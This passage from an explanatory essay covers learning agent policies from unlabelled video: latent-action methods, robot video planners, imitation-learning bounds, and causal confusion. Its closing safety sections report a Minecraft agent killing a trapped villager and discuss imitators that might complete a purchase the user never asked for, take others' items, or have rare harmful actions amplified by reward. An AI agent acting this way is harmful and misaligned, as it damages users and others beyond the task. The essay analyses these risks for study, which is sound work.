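In the second stage, h̃ stays fixed and a policy π̃ learns to predict the code from the current state alone. This is behavioural cloning with codes in place of actions, and it minimises the average of

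‖h̃(s, s′) − π̃(s)‖²

The third stage is the only one that uses labels. A small decoder, φ, learns to turn the policy's output into a real action by minimising the average of

−log φ(a | π̃(s))

Morin and colleagues noticed that this last stage uses the labels inefficiently. Suppose the code is −1 for a step left, +1 for a step right and 0 for standing still. At a fork where half the people go each way, the policy does best in the second stage by predicting the average, which is 0. It also predicts 0 where everyone stands still. The decoder receives only the 0, so it can't distinguish the two situations. Real codes have many dimensions, so exact matches like this are less likely, but the decoder still has to learn from outputs that average different choices together.

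Their version, LAPO+, keeps the first stage and reorders the rest. The decoder learns from the code inferred from what really happened, minimising the average of

−log φ(a | h̃(s, s′))

At the fork, it now receives −1 or +1, and a few labels are enough to match these to "left" and "right". The decoder then labels all the video, and an ordinary policy learns by cloning those labels. LAPO+ therefore uses its labels to learn to infer actions, which is the easier problem, whereas LAPO uses them to learn to predict what people will do. Morin and colleagues found that LAPO+ outperformed LAPO on the Procgen games.

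### When the background moves

Both methods assume that the person or agent causes most of the change between two frames. A small example shows what happens when this assumption fails.

Suppose a hand moves left or right, each with probability one half, and its movement decides whether each of 20 pixels is black (0) or white (1). Behind it, a television switches at random between a dark and a bright picture, which decides 400 pixels. The code has room for one yes-or-no answer. For every pixel that the code leaves uncertain, the best prediction is 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25. The total error is then:

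| What the code records | Uncertain pixels | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the hand | 400 | 100 |
| Picture on the television | 20 | 5 |

Training produces a code that records the television instead of the hand. A decoder that receives this code can name the hand's movement no better than chance, however many labels it is trained on. If the television had been off, the same training would have produced a code that records the hand.

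Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* on four simulated bodies that had to run, hop or walk. They collected 5,000 trajectories per task, with videos playing in the background, a shaking camera and changes to the body's colour. Cloning could still recover expert performance when it had all the true actions, so the distractions did not make the tasks impossible.

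LAPO largely failed. With the same small number of labels, it did worse than both plain cloning and an ordinary IDM, even though it had also learned from all the unlabelled video. Nikulin and colleagues then stopped rounding the codes and enlarged them from 128 numbers to 8,192, reasoning that a model that can't separate actions from background should encode everything and let the decoder pick out the actions. They also compared frames up to ten steps apart and had the model predict a compact summary of the next frame rather than every pixel. After these changes, a simple classifier could recover the true actions from the codes about eight times as accurately. But the resulting agents improved by at most a factor of two, which left them only slightly better than plain cloning.

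The large gain came from using the labels earlier. The researchers had labels for at most 128 trajectories per task, about 2.5% of the data, and had used them only for the decoder. When they also used them in the first stage, requiring the codes to predict the known actions, performance improved by a factor of 4.2 on average. The agents reached 44% of the score that cloning achieved with every action labelled, and beat all the other methods that had the same labels.

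Even that result is somewhat optimistic, because Nikulin and colleagues tuned the latent-action methods by checking the codes against true actions, which nobody has for web video. They did this to estimate the best performance each method could reach.

### What video alone cannot identify

More footage would not always solve the problem. Imagine a video of two dots that each move left or right at random. The agent controls one, and the other is a passer-by. Swapping their roles would leave the video unchanged, so no amount of it can reveal which dot is the agent. Recorded actions settle the question at the first labelled step in which the dots move in different directions. That happens in half of all steps, so the chance that ten labelled steps leave it open is

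(1/2)¹⁰ = 1 / 1,024

This is an extreme case, since real passers-by rarely look and move exactly like the agent. A 2024 theoretical result by Misra and colleagues, summarised by Nikulin and colleagues, covers a broader case. It concerns learning a description of the scene that keeps only what the agent needs for control. When the background has patterns that persist over time, learning this description from video can take exponentially more data than learning it from recordings with actions. Persistence matters because random flicker differs in every frame and doesn't help a model predict the next one, whereas a person walking past moves as predictably as the agent does. Misra and colleagues suspected that latent actions have the same weakness but did not examine them, so Nikulin and colleagues ran their experiments.

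A different body adds a further problem because LAPO's losses don't require the same code for a human hand moving left and a gripper moving left. If the codes differ, labels from the robot can't be used to work out which actions the codes in human videos represent. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Robot Learning via Separate Forward and Inverse Dynamics Pretraining*, make a similar criticism, that the learned codes may not match the actions a particular robot can carry out.

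In practice, the codes can carry over to some extent. Nikulin and colleagues point to LAPA, an earlier system that learned latent actions only from videos of people handling objects but still outperformed a model pretrained on labelled robot demonstrations. Latent actions need fairly still backgrounds, which robot datasets and many human ones have. *CLAP* (Shorinwa, 2026) uses the codes only as a first step. The model learns general physics from unlabelled videos of people and robots, then learns to connect its predictions to the position and angle of the robot's gripper. CLAP predicts what an action will look like and does not choose actions, but it matched or came close to models built for a single robot.

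### Predicting the robot's next few seconds

The third response is to use a video planner with an IDM. Its practical advantage in robotics is that the planner can learn from human and web video, so only the IDM needs training data with robot actions.

The robot maker 1X (2026) describes such a system for its humanoid, NEO. The planner started as a video generator with 14 billion weights, trained on web video. The company trained it further on 900 hours of first-person human video and then on 70 hours of robot recordings. After training on the human video alone, the planner had learned how people handle objects but had trouble generating videos of NEO doing so. It learned what NEO looks like and how it moves from the robot recordings. The IDM therefore only interprets frames of a robot, and the video model has to handle the difference between bodies.

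The IDM learned from 400 hours of robot data, including random movements. It doesn't need skilled demonstrations because it only has to recognise how the robot moved.

The 70 hours consisted almost entirely of picking things up and putting them down. According to 1X, NEO could still attempt tasks such as ironing a shirt, opening a sliding door and using both hands together, but pouring and drawing remained difficult. The company ran each task 30 times and compared versions of the system with and without the first-person human video. Only the version with both human video and more detailed captions ever succeeded at scrubbing a dish, the hardest task compared. All versions did about equally well at grabbing a bag of chips, which resembled the robot data. This pattern fits the idea that human video supplies skills missing from the robot data, although 1X's staff knew which version they were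 testing.

The system is slow. It takes 11 seconds to generate five seconds of video and one more second to extract the actions. A robot that stopped to plan each time would move for only 5 of every 17 seconds, and it would not change its plan if a cup slipped while it was moving.

Rhoda AI's *Causal Video Models Are Data-Efficient Robot Policy Learners* (2026) describes the same split between a video model and an IDM. The company says that its system learns new tasks with little data, remembers long stretches of the past, and can learn a task from one example. It also presents scaling as a benefit. According to the company's account in The Robot Report's *Rhoda AI exits stealth with $450M to train robots from video* (2026), training begins with hundreds of millions of videos and ends with robot data. That makes Rhoda one of the largest efforts to train robots from web video, but these are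 a company's claims about its own product.

### Predicting frames and movements together

Other groups train one network, called a *world action model*, to predict both the frames and the robot's actions. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) describes DreamZero, which also starts from a video generator with 14 billion weights but runs fast enough to update its actions seven times a second. In tests on real robots, it generalised to new tasks and surroundings more than twice as well as leading models that start from a vision-language model. Video-only demonstrations by people or other robots improved it further, which is direct evidence that unlabelled video of a different body can help.

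NeuroAI Lab also trains on internet video and footage of many kinds of robot, but its recorded actions all come from one type of two-armed robot.

Runway's *Praxis-1*, a world action model whose weights anyone can download, builds on the company's work in video generation. *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics* (O'Shei, 2026) relays the company's results. The model succeeded in 46.2% of 1,200 episodes on RoboLab-120, NVIDIA's robotics benchmark, and outperformed open alternatives. Partners adapted it to a legged humanoid, an industrial arm and a two-armed packing station. After half an hour of examples, one of these robots cleared a disordered pile of planks in six out of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to over 80%. The benchmark result is more precise, but the model still failed in more than half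 of the benchmark episodes.

### Right future, wrong movement

1X reports that its robot NEO sometimes reaches too far or not far enough even when the generated video shows the task succeeding. The company attributes these errors to the video model, which represents depth poorly because it was trained on single-camera footage. In such footage, a hand ten centimetres short of a cup can look much the same as one touching it.

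Bad videos are also a problem. When the generated video showed the wrong thing, such as NEO picking up the whole box when told to pull out a tissue, the robot almost never succeeded. 1X therefore tried generating eight videos and carrying out the best one, which raised success at pulling a tissue from 30% to 45%. If bad videos were the only cause of failure and each video had an independent 30% chance of being good, the chance of at least one good video among eight would be

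1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 94%

The large shortfall means that one of these assumptions is wrong or that the selection often missed the best video. The eight videos may have shared the same mistake, or the robot may have failed to follow good ones. The overshooting suggests that the robot's failure to follow good videos explains at least part of the shortfall.

*What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence. On tasks missing from the training data, robots almost never carried out the futures that a world action model had predicted. When the researchers used a separate, frozen IDM that describes movement relative to the camera to turn those futures into actions, success rose to 47%. The predictions must already have been good enough for many of the tasks, and the model had failed to convert them into movements. One likely reason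 is that a network trained on frames and actions together learns which movements go with its training tasks, while a separate IDM can learn how movements look in general.

Zhang and colleagues also think the IDM is the bottleneck, because researchers have put most of their effort into the video model. To address this, they combine latent actions with a video planner. They pretrain the IDM on unlabelled videos of people and robots by having it produce codes for changes over about one second, then train it further on robot data. To save time, the planner runs only the first step of video generation, which produces the rough motion without the details.

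On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm receives five instructions in a row, their system completed an average of 4.51. It succeeded 51.2% of the time on a second simulated benchmark and 81.3% of the time on a real arm. The CALVIN test took place in a room absent from the labelled training data, but the video model had been pretrained partly on recordings from the same benchmark. The system also beat the best earlier ones on CALVIN by at most 4.2%, so the score is only modest evidence that pretraining the IDM removes the bottleneck.

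## What imitation guarantees, and under which assumptions

Given unlimited recordings, correct action labels and a flexible enough model, behavioural cloning is mathematically guaranteed to produce a policy that acts as the demonstrators did, whether in games, office software or robotics. Web video violates these conditions in several ways, and more footage solves only some of these problems.

### The ideal case

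Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, states the guarantee exactly. Let h be everything the learner has to go on at some moment, meaning the recording so far and any instruction. Let p(a | h) be the probability that a demonstrator takes action a after h. Suppose that the model can represent these probabilities and that training finds the lowest possible average loss over the full distribution of recordings, not just a sample. Then

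π(a | h) = p(a | h)

for essentially every h that demonstrators reach.

The proof takes one step. The average loss of any policy is

average loss = unpredictability of the demonstrators + average of D(p ‖ π)

where D is the KL divergence. Training can't change how unpredictable the demonstrators are, so it can only reduce D, which is zero only when π and p match.

If the demonstrators used no information besides h, the policy also matches them over whole trajectories. It starts in the same situations and acts with the same probabilities, so it reaches the same situations equally often at every later step. If 80% of players make a crafting table within a minute, the policy does so in 80% of its attempts.

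The guarantee doesn't cover situations that no demonstrator reached, because the policy's behaviour there doesn't affect the loss. This doesn't matter in the ideal case, where the policy never reaches such situations, but a real policy can reach one after a single mistake.

Video planners also converge to these probabilities, but Yu points out that this depends on sampling the predicted futures at random. If 60% of players go left, a planner that always follows the most likely future goes left every time.

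### How small mistakes add up

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the total loss from a cloned policy's mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has T steps and each bad step adds 1 to the loss. In situations that demonstrators reach at step t, the policy takes a wrong action with probability eₜ, and e is the average of eₜ over all steps.

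In the worst case, one wrong action takes the agent somewhere unfamiliar and every later step goes wrong too. A first mistake at step t then costs T − t + 1, which is at most T. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most eₜ, so

extra cost ≤ Σₜ eₜ (T − t + 1) ≤ T × Σₜ eₜ = T²e

Take a task of 1,000 steps, about as many as a proficient player needs for a crafting table, and a policy that goes wrong once in 10,000 steps. The table shows the expected number of bad steps:

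| Length of task | Agent recovers at once | Agent never recovers | Bound, T²e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 0.1 | 48 | 100 |
| 2,000 steps | 0.2 | 187 | 400 |

When the agent can't recover from a mistake, doubling the length of the task almost quadruples the total loss. The loss reaches the bound only if all the mistakes come at the first step.

Mistakes are easier to recover from in most real tasks. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a better bound of uTe, where u is the most loss that one wrong action could add if the demonstrator took over immediately afterwards. If a player could always undo the damage within 20 steps, the loss over 1,000 steps would be at most 20 × 1,000 × 0.0001 = 2. But here e is the error rate in situations that the policy itself reaches, and cloning keeps the error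 low only in situations that demonstrators reach.

A low average error can also hide mistakes at the steps that matter most. *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* (Kanervisto, Karttunen and Hautamäki, 2020) describes an agent trained on labelled human play, in a version of the game where a single command crafts an item. Players used the main crafting command in only 0.07% of the recorded steps. A policy that never used it would be right about that command 99.93% of the time but would never make a crafting table. The trained agent did learn to make the table but often failed to put it down. When the researchers hard-coded the crafting steps, the scores of three trained agents rose by 30%, 37% and 92%.

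### A better bound, and a worse one

In 2024, Foster and colleagues derived a better bound for the logarithmic loss that behavioural cloning normally uses. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, summarise it in terms of how many demonstrations a learner needs. Suppose the score for a whole task is at most 1 and the policy should come within δ of the demonstrators' average. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, the number is

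| Demonstrators | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|
| Always act the same way in the same situation | log N / δ |
| Vary in what they do | σ² log N / δ² |

N is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and σ² is the variance of the demonstrators' scores. Neither formula contains T. The per-action losses sum to the negative log-probability that the policy assigns to the player's whole sequence of actions, so training compares policies on entire recordings. A longer task leaves more room for error, but each recording also contains more evidence about how people act.

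This removes much of the reason for pessimism about long tasks, with two reservations. Web players vary a great deal, so the slower rate applies, and halving the gap takes about four times as many demonstrations. The bound also assumes that the demonstrators' policy is among those the learner can choose. This is false for the Minecraft policy, which has six seconds of memory and so can't represent a player who remembers where the furnace was a minute ago, however much video it trains on. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies learners for which the assumption fails.

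Continuous actions are a bigger problem than discrete ones, because a keypress can match the player's exactly, while a robot joint that should turn by 10 degrees will always turn by slightly more or less. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that such errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. A deviation of 0.1 millimetres that grows by 10% per step becomes about 1.4 metres after 100 steps, because 1.1¹⁰⁰ is about 13,800.

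This can happen even in a stable system, one that settles down by itself after a disturbance. The proof uses two machines, each with its own demonstrator, and too few recordings to determine which machine the learner has. The commands that steady one machine destabilise the other. Sending no commands would be safe for both, but the demonstrators didn't do that. In a simulation based on this idea, sending no commands or random ones caused larger errors at first but eventually did better than every learned policy.

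The result covers any method that learns only from demonstrations and produces a simple policy, one that responds smoothly to the current state and has the same amount of randomness in every state. Many robot policies are more complex. Some commit to several actions at a time (*action chunking*), and others generate actions with diffusion models like those used for images. Both did better than simple cloning in the simulation. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) makes the case for chunking and for deliberately varied demonstrations. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that ordinary cloning avoids the problem if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the usual path. So the exponential result doesn't rule out robots learning by imitation, but it is a reason to choose policies and data carefully.

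### Label errors that more video can't fix

A policy trained on pseudo-labels converges to those labels instead of the true actions. Morin and colleagues showed with a bound that small errors in the inverse dynamics model (IDM) lead to small policy errors. Whether more video reduces the policy errors depends on the kind of error the IDM makes.

Suppose players in some situation move the mouse 10 pixels to the right. An IDM's labels are correct on average but typically off by 5 pixels in either direction. The policy learns the average of the labels, and with n independent examples this average is typically off by 5 / √n. Now suppose the IDM also underestimates every movement by 2 pixels, perhaps because the players in the labelled seed used a different mouse sensitivity. The typical error becomes √(25 / n + 4):

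| Examples | Random error only | With a constant error of 2 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 2.0 |

More video removes the random error and leaves the constant one.

With keypresses, even random labelling mistakes don't always cancel out. Suppose 700 of 1,000 players turn left and 300 turn right, and the IDM mislabels a random 10% of each group. It labels 70 left turns as right turns but only 30 right turns as left turns. That leaves 660 turns labelled as left, so the policy learns to turn left 66% of the time instead of 70%, and training on more video only brings it closer to 66%. The mistakes cancel only when the IDM mislabels equal numbers of left and right turns. This happens if the IDM gives the correct probabilities for the people in the videos and researchers draw the labels at random from those probabilities.

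A larger seed doesn't necessarily make the probabilities correct, because wherever the frames are ambiguous, the labels reflect the seed players' habits instead of the web players', as in the scrolling example.

Some systematic errors affect every instance of an action. For example, if an IDM misses every save command because saving leaves no trace on screen, a policy trained on its labels never saves, no matter how much video it learns from. Testing the policy on more web video won't reveal the error, because the same IDM labels the test video. Finding it requires recordings that include the true actions.

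### What people post and what they cut

Even with perfect labels, the policy learns the habits of the people in the videos, who may differ from other players. They perform for an audience and choose which sessions to upload. The effect of this is hard to measure because most ordinary play goes unrecorded.

Editing can distort the apparent results of an action even more than how often people take it. Suppose 100 players reach a river of lava. Eighty build a bridge and cross safely, and 20 jump, of whom 10 fall in. If the uploaders cut every fall, the videos show 80 bridges and 10 jumps:

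| | All players | Edited videos |
|---|---|---|
| Share who jump | 20% | 11% |
| Jumps that succeed | 50% | 100% |

A policy cloned from these videos jumps in 11% of its attempts, less often than real players do. But a value function learned from the same videos would assign jumping the same value as building a bridge. An agent that picks the action with the highest value could then jump every time, and half its attempts would end in the lava. Uploaders might instead keep the spectacular falls and cut the dull bridges, which would make jumping look worse than it is.

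Cutting also removes examples of people recovering from mistakes. Suppose players in a set of videos climb out of a pit 200 times, and cutting removes 90% of these scenes. The agent then has only 20 examples, although it probably falls into pits more often than people do. Removing mistakes may therefore produce better demonstrations but a less robust agent, and an unedited stream by a clumsy player could be more useful than a polished tutorial. Removing mistakes also narrows the spread of situations in the data, which Simchowitz and colleagues' result suggests is harmful when actions are continuous.

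### Reasons that are not in the video

The guarantee for whole trajectories assumes that the demonstrators acted only on what the learner can see. But players also use sounds, maps on a second monitor and things they remember from yesterday. Such information is a *confounder* when it affects both a player's action and its result.

Suppose a player has to choose between two tunnels, one of which leads to diamonds. The player has a map on another screen and picks the right tunnel 95% of the time. Further in, there may be gravel, which is three times as common in the wrong tunnel. Players who see gravel check the map, carry on if they are in the right tunnel and turn back if they are not. Among players in the videos who see gravel, the share in the right tunnel is

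(0.95 × 1) / (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 3) ≈ 0.86

A cloned policy therefore carries on 86% of the time when it sees gravel. But the policy has no map and chose its tunnel at random, so its real chance of being in the right one is

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3) = 0.25

The policy has learned exactly how often people keep going after they choose a tunnel. It goes wrong because it treats its own choice of tunnel as good evidence of where the diamonds are, although only a person's choice is.

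In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this mistake a *self-delusion*. In their simplest example, one box holds a prize, another holds a frog, and an expert knows which is which. A model trained on the expert's choices picks a box at random, then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside.

Their solution is to treat the agent's own actions as interventions, so that the model updates only on what happens after an action and not on the choice of action itself. In the tunnel example, this gives the correct 25%. However, the model has to represent the hidden cause and how it affects the action, which an ordinary policy trained on video does not do. The problem disappears when the video shows what the player knew, for example when the map is on screen.

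Conditioning a policy on a goal can cause the same problem. Most players who find a diamond within a minute probably knew where to dig. A policy given the goal of finding a diamond within a minute may dig as decisively as those players did, but without their information about where the diamond is.

### Copying the wrong cause

A policy can also go wrong when everything relevant is visible. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking very well because drivers usually keep the brake pressed for a while, so a policy can achieve a low loss by braking whenever the light is on. When this policy drives the car, it never starts braking, because the light stays off until the brake is pressed.

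The policy's own past actions often play the role of the light. De Haan and colleagues added a small number showing the previous action to the screen of the video game *Pong*. The cloned policy predicted unseen demonstrations better with the number than without it, but played worse. They point to a similar result from an earlier study of driving in the game *Grand Theft Auto V*, in which one policy received the car's recent path and the other did not:

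| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recorded driving (lower is better) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance driven (higher is better) | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The number of collisions varied widely, but the difference in distance is large. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) likewise describes the typical symptom of causal confusion as low loss on recordings but poor control. The early Minecraft agents' habit of standing still may be another example.

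### What a longer memory can fix

A longer memory helps when the reason for an action appeared earlier in the video. If a player opened the map on screen 40 seconds before reaching the tunnels, a policy with a minute of memory can use the map to choose the right tunnel, but one with six seconds can't. FDM-1's context of nearly two hours should therefore capture many causes in screen recordings that a shorter context would miss, though not those that never appeared on screen.

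More history also gives the policy more opportunities to copy its own past actions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the *copycat problem*. Kanervisto and colleagues found that past frames made their Minecraft agent worse, so they used only the current frame. Later Minecraft policies use past frames successfully, and Yue and colleagues report that scaling up behavioural cloning improves causal reasoning. The problem may therefore shrink as models and datasets grow.

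Researchers can also show the model which parts of the picture matter. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of human gaze to discourage a policy from relying on irrelevant details. Web videos almost never include such recordings, so this would work mainly for the labelled seed.

### What practice and corrections can fix

An agent can learn things by acting that it can't learn from recordings. Yu constructs two worlds that produce identical recordings. In both, demonstrators always take an action worth half a point. An alternative that nobody tries is worth a full point in one world and nothing in the other. Cloning never tries the alternative, so in the first world it loses half a point compared with the best choice. Any method that learns only from the recordings must lose at least a quarter of a point in one of the worlds. An agent that can try the alternative once learns which world it is in.

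De Haan and colleagues let the imitator practise to find out which inputs cause the demonstrator's actions. Each of n inputs may or may not be a cause, which gives 2ⁿ combinations. They train one network that can act on any combination, then test different combinations and keep those that earn the most reward. Alternatively, they ask an expert what to do in the states where the choice of combination changes the action most. Pfrommer and colleagues need neither rewards nor an expert's answers because they vary the starting state of each attempt. They tested this on two simple control tasks.

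Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, show that removing misleading inputs is not enough on long tasks. In their main example, a simulated ant-like robot crosses a maze in a hidden wind. The robot has a compass, but the wind disturbs its reading, so what the compass seems to indicate about the right turn changes with the wind. Ordinary imitation methods almost never reached the exit. Behavioural cloning did much better once the researchers used a diagram of causes and effects to remove inputs like the compass, but its success fell as the tasks got longer:

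| Task | Typical steps to the exit | Success relative to the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 300 | 89% |
| Ant, large maze | 700 | 71% |
| Humanoid, medium maze | Over 1,000 | 31% |

In the large maze, the robot followed the demonstrator's path at first, then drifted off it and couldn't get back. Length isn't the only difference, because the humanoid is also harder to control. When Tagor and colleagues combined the same diagram with practice in the maze, the robots averaged about 90% of the demonstrator's success rate. Their method requires someone to know the causal diagram, which is realistic for a simulated maze but not for millions of hours of miscellaneous video.

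Corrective data address compounding errors most directly. Ross and colleagues' method, *DAgger*, first trains a policy on demonstrations and lets it act. An expert then labels each situation the policy reached with the action the expert would have taken. The researchers add these labels to the dataset, retrain the policy and repeat. The policy thus learns what to do after its own mistakes, so the cost can grow in proportion to uT instead of T². DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering in a racing game and at playing *Super Mario Bros.*

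Web video can't supply these corrections, because nobody in it is responding to the agent's mistakes. Paid contractors could supply them by taking over whenever the agent gets stuck. Their recordings would have true action labels and would show recoveries from the situations the agent gets into, the scenes edited videos are most likely to lack.

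## What imitation leaves open about conduct

A policy that copied its demonstrators perfectly would act like a typical demonstrator. Users may want it to be competent, pursue their goal and behave acceptably, but perfect imitation guarantees none of these.

Only 12% of the contractors who set out to make a diamond pickaxe had one after ten minutes, so an agent that imitated them perfectly would fail to make one within that time in 88% of attempts.

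Habits learned from video can also conflict with what a user wants. Suppose someone fills in a flight booking to see the total price, then asks an agent to write the price down. Most people in screen recordings who reach the page showing the total go on to pay, so a policy that imitates them may buy the ticket.

Behaviour that is typical and acceptable in the recordings may be unacceptable elsewhere. The agent that Baker and colleagues cloned from web video found villages and took rare items from the chests, as players do. This harms nobody in a solo game, but on a family's shared server the chests may belong to someone. The researchers also tried to exclude multiplayer videos, so their agent probably saw few examples of players respecting each other's property.

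### Why copying people seems fairly safe

Imitation still looks like a safer starting point than reward. An agent that maximises a reward looks for whatever scores highest, including strategies its designers never imagined. A good imitator does roughly what people do, and people rarely cause serious damage while editing a spreadsheet or digging for iron. The argument has four premises:

1. The people in the recordings rarely do serious harm.
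2. The policy does each thing about as often as they do.
3. The policy meets situations like those in the recordings.
4. No later training moves it away from what people do.

If all four are true, an hour of the policy's work is about as risky as an hour of a person's. The total risk can still be large, because a developer can run many copies. If people make a serious mistake once in 10,000 hours, copies that run for a million hours in total will make about 100. The copies also share weaknesses, so a situation that makes one copy fail will probably make the rest fail too.

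Whether human behaviour is worth imitating depends on the activity. People click through security warnings and accept terms they haven't read, and a policy cloned from screen recordings would learn to do the same. Filtering the videos can remove some bad behaviour, but only if someone has thought to look for it.

### Choosing among the better human actions

An imitator is safe partly because it doesn't try to do better than people. A *quantilizer* tries to do somewhat better while limiting the added risk. It takes the actions or plans that a trusted source might produce, ranks them by expected reward, and chooses at random from the best fraction, q. Taylor (2016) investigated the method, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes it as closely related to penalising a policy for departing from a trusted one.

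A cloned policy could supply the plans that a quantilizer chooses from. Suppose it produces 1,000 plans for collecting iron, and one of them is to kill the iron golem guarding a village for the iron it drops. An agent that picks the plan with the highest reward may choose this one every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses at random from the best 100 plans, so even if the golem plan ranks first, its probability rises only from 0.1% to 1%.

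The same limit applies to every plan. If π₀ is the source and Q the quantilizer, then

Q(plan) ≤ π₀(plan) / q

so the expected harm is at most 1/q times the source's expected harm. Nobody has to list the possible harms in advance, because the limit covers all of them.

The limit is much weaker if the agent chooses separately at every step. Ten choices in a row with q = 0.5 can make a harmful sequence 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely. The quantilizer should therefore choose a whole plan at once, which is difficult in a game where the agent can't predict what it will meet.

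The limit also depends on how the source behaves, which can differ from how people behave. If no player would kill the golem but an imperfect clone proposes killing it in one of every 1,000 plans, the quantilizer may still kill it 1% of the time.

### The villager under the leaves

An agent trained from Minecraft video has already done something its designers presumably didn't want. Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability in Action*, tested whether it could mistake a villager in brown clothes for a tree trunk. They suspected it might, because vision models often recognise objects by misleading features.

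The researchers first looked for villagers who happened to be standing under leaves. The agent sometimes attacked these villagers, but they ran off and it stopped attacking. The researchers then used four invisible blocks to hold a villager in place, with leaves and logs overhead. In about 30% of episodes, the agent killed the villager, which takes around 20 punches.

In one recorded episode, the agent punched a villager for about three seconds, then looked up and chopped the logs above. It seems to have been trying to collect wood throughout, and plausibly misidentified the villager as wood.

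Jucys and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in an unfamiliar situation. The term may not fit, since the agent could have been trying to collect wood, as intended, and misjudged what was in front of it. Either way, the agent's competence at its usual task did not prevent the attack.

The case is evidence against the third premise, because few recordings can show a villager trapped under a tree. It is weaker evidence about imitation alone, because Baker and colleagues had trained this agent further with rewards for making a diamond pickaxe. Players hold down the attack button when facing a tree, and the rewards encouraged the agent to collect logs, so either stage of training could have produced the mistake. Jucys and colleagues also studied only one trained network, and they warn that retraining it from a different random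 start might change how it treats the villager. They did briefly try STEVE-1, the instruction-following agent built on the same Minecraft policy, and easily got it to chop up village houses.

They also tested a simple safeguard that blocked any attack to which the agent gave a probability below 99%. When the agent faces a real tree, that probability is often above 99.99%. With the safeguard, the agent left the villager alone and stopped swinging at empty air. It still chopped a tree and made a wooden pickaxe, but the threshold then left it stuck trying to dig through grass, and it didn't complete the task.

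Rare behaviour is also hard to find by testing. In another experiment, Jucys and colleagues gave the agent enough logs to make a crafting table. On the first try, it picked up the logs in its inventory, dropped them and went off to chop trees. The researchers needed more than 500 further episodes to see this again. If the true rate is one in 500, a test of 100 episodes has only an 18% chance of catching it:

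1 − (499/500)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

One episode takes about 15 minutes of processor time, so 500 take about 125 hours. That is practical for one suspicious behaviour but not for every situation an agent might meet.

### When reward amplifies a rare action

The fourth premise fails as soon as developers train the policy on a reward. They often add a penalty for moving away from the cloned policy. The direction of this penalty partly determines whether the agent's behaviour stays human.

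Suppose the cloned policy, π₀, attacks a villager with probability 1 in 10,000, and reward training produces a policy, π, that does so with probability one half. The penalty that Baker and colleagues used, D(π₀ ‖ π), would be 0.69 before weighting, whereas the reverse, D(π ‖ π₀), would be 3.9. The penalty they used, which was meant to preserve the pickaxe agent's skills, therefore did little to discourage new behaviour.

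Cohen and colleagues study D(π ‖ π₀), the direction that suits safety better. Developers of language models commonly use it, and so did the Minecraft agent in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. If β sets the strength of this penalty, the policy with the best balance of reward and penalty is

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(R(y) / β)

where y is a course of behaviour and R(y) its reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this formula and describes the result as the original policy, tilted exponentially by the reward.

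The tilt can be large. If β is 0.1 and an unwanted behaviour earns a reward of 1 while everything else earns 0, the formula multiplies that behaviour's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Behaviour that the cloned policy would show once in 22,000 attempts then happens about half the time. Behaviour with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero, but neural networks rarely assign that probability to an action.

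### Why the imitator can't rule things out

If a cloned policy gave only negligible probability to things its demonstrators would never do, a penalty of this kind would keep the agent close to human behaviour. Cohen and colleagues argue that a good imitator can't be so certain. Their argument has four steps:

1. In an unfamiliar situation, the imitator doesn't know what the demonstrators would do, so it has to give some probability to actions they would never take.
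2. Reinforcement learning can find those actions and make them common.
3. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward are simple, in the sense that a short program can describe them. "Search for the most rewarding actions and take them" is a short instruction, even if carrying it out is hard.
4. An imitator that prefers simple explanations is especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviour.

A policy can stay close to an imitator and still be far from the people it imitates, partly because training the imitator controls the wrong divergence. Suppose trusted people never attack villagers, and their imitator does so 1% of the time. The divergence that cloning minimises, D(people ‖ imitator), is only 0.01. Now suppose a new policy matches the imitator, so it also attacks 1% of the time. Its divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from the people, D(policy ‖ people), is infinite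 because it does something they never do.

Cohen and colleagues make the argument precise using an ideal imitator based on *Solomonoff induction*. It considers every program that could predict what the demonstrators do next. A program n bits long starts with a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁿ, and programs gain or lose weight according to how well they predict the recordings.

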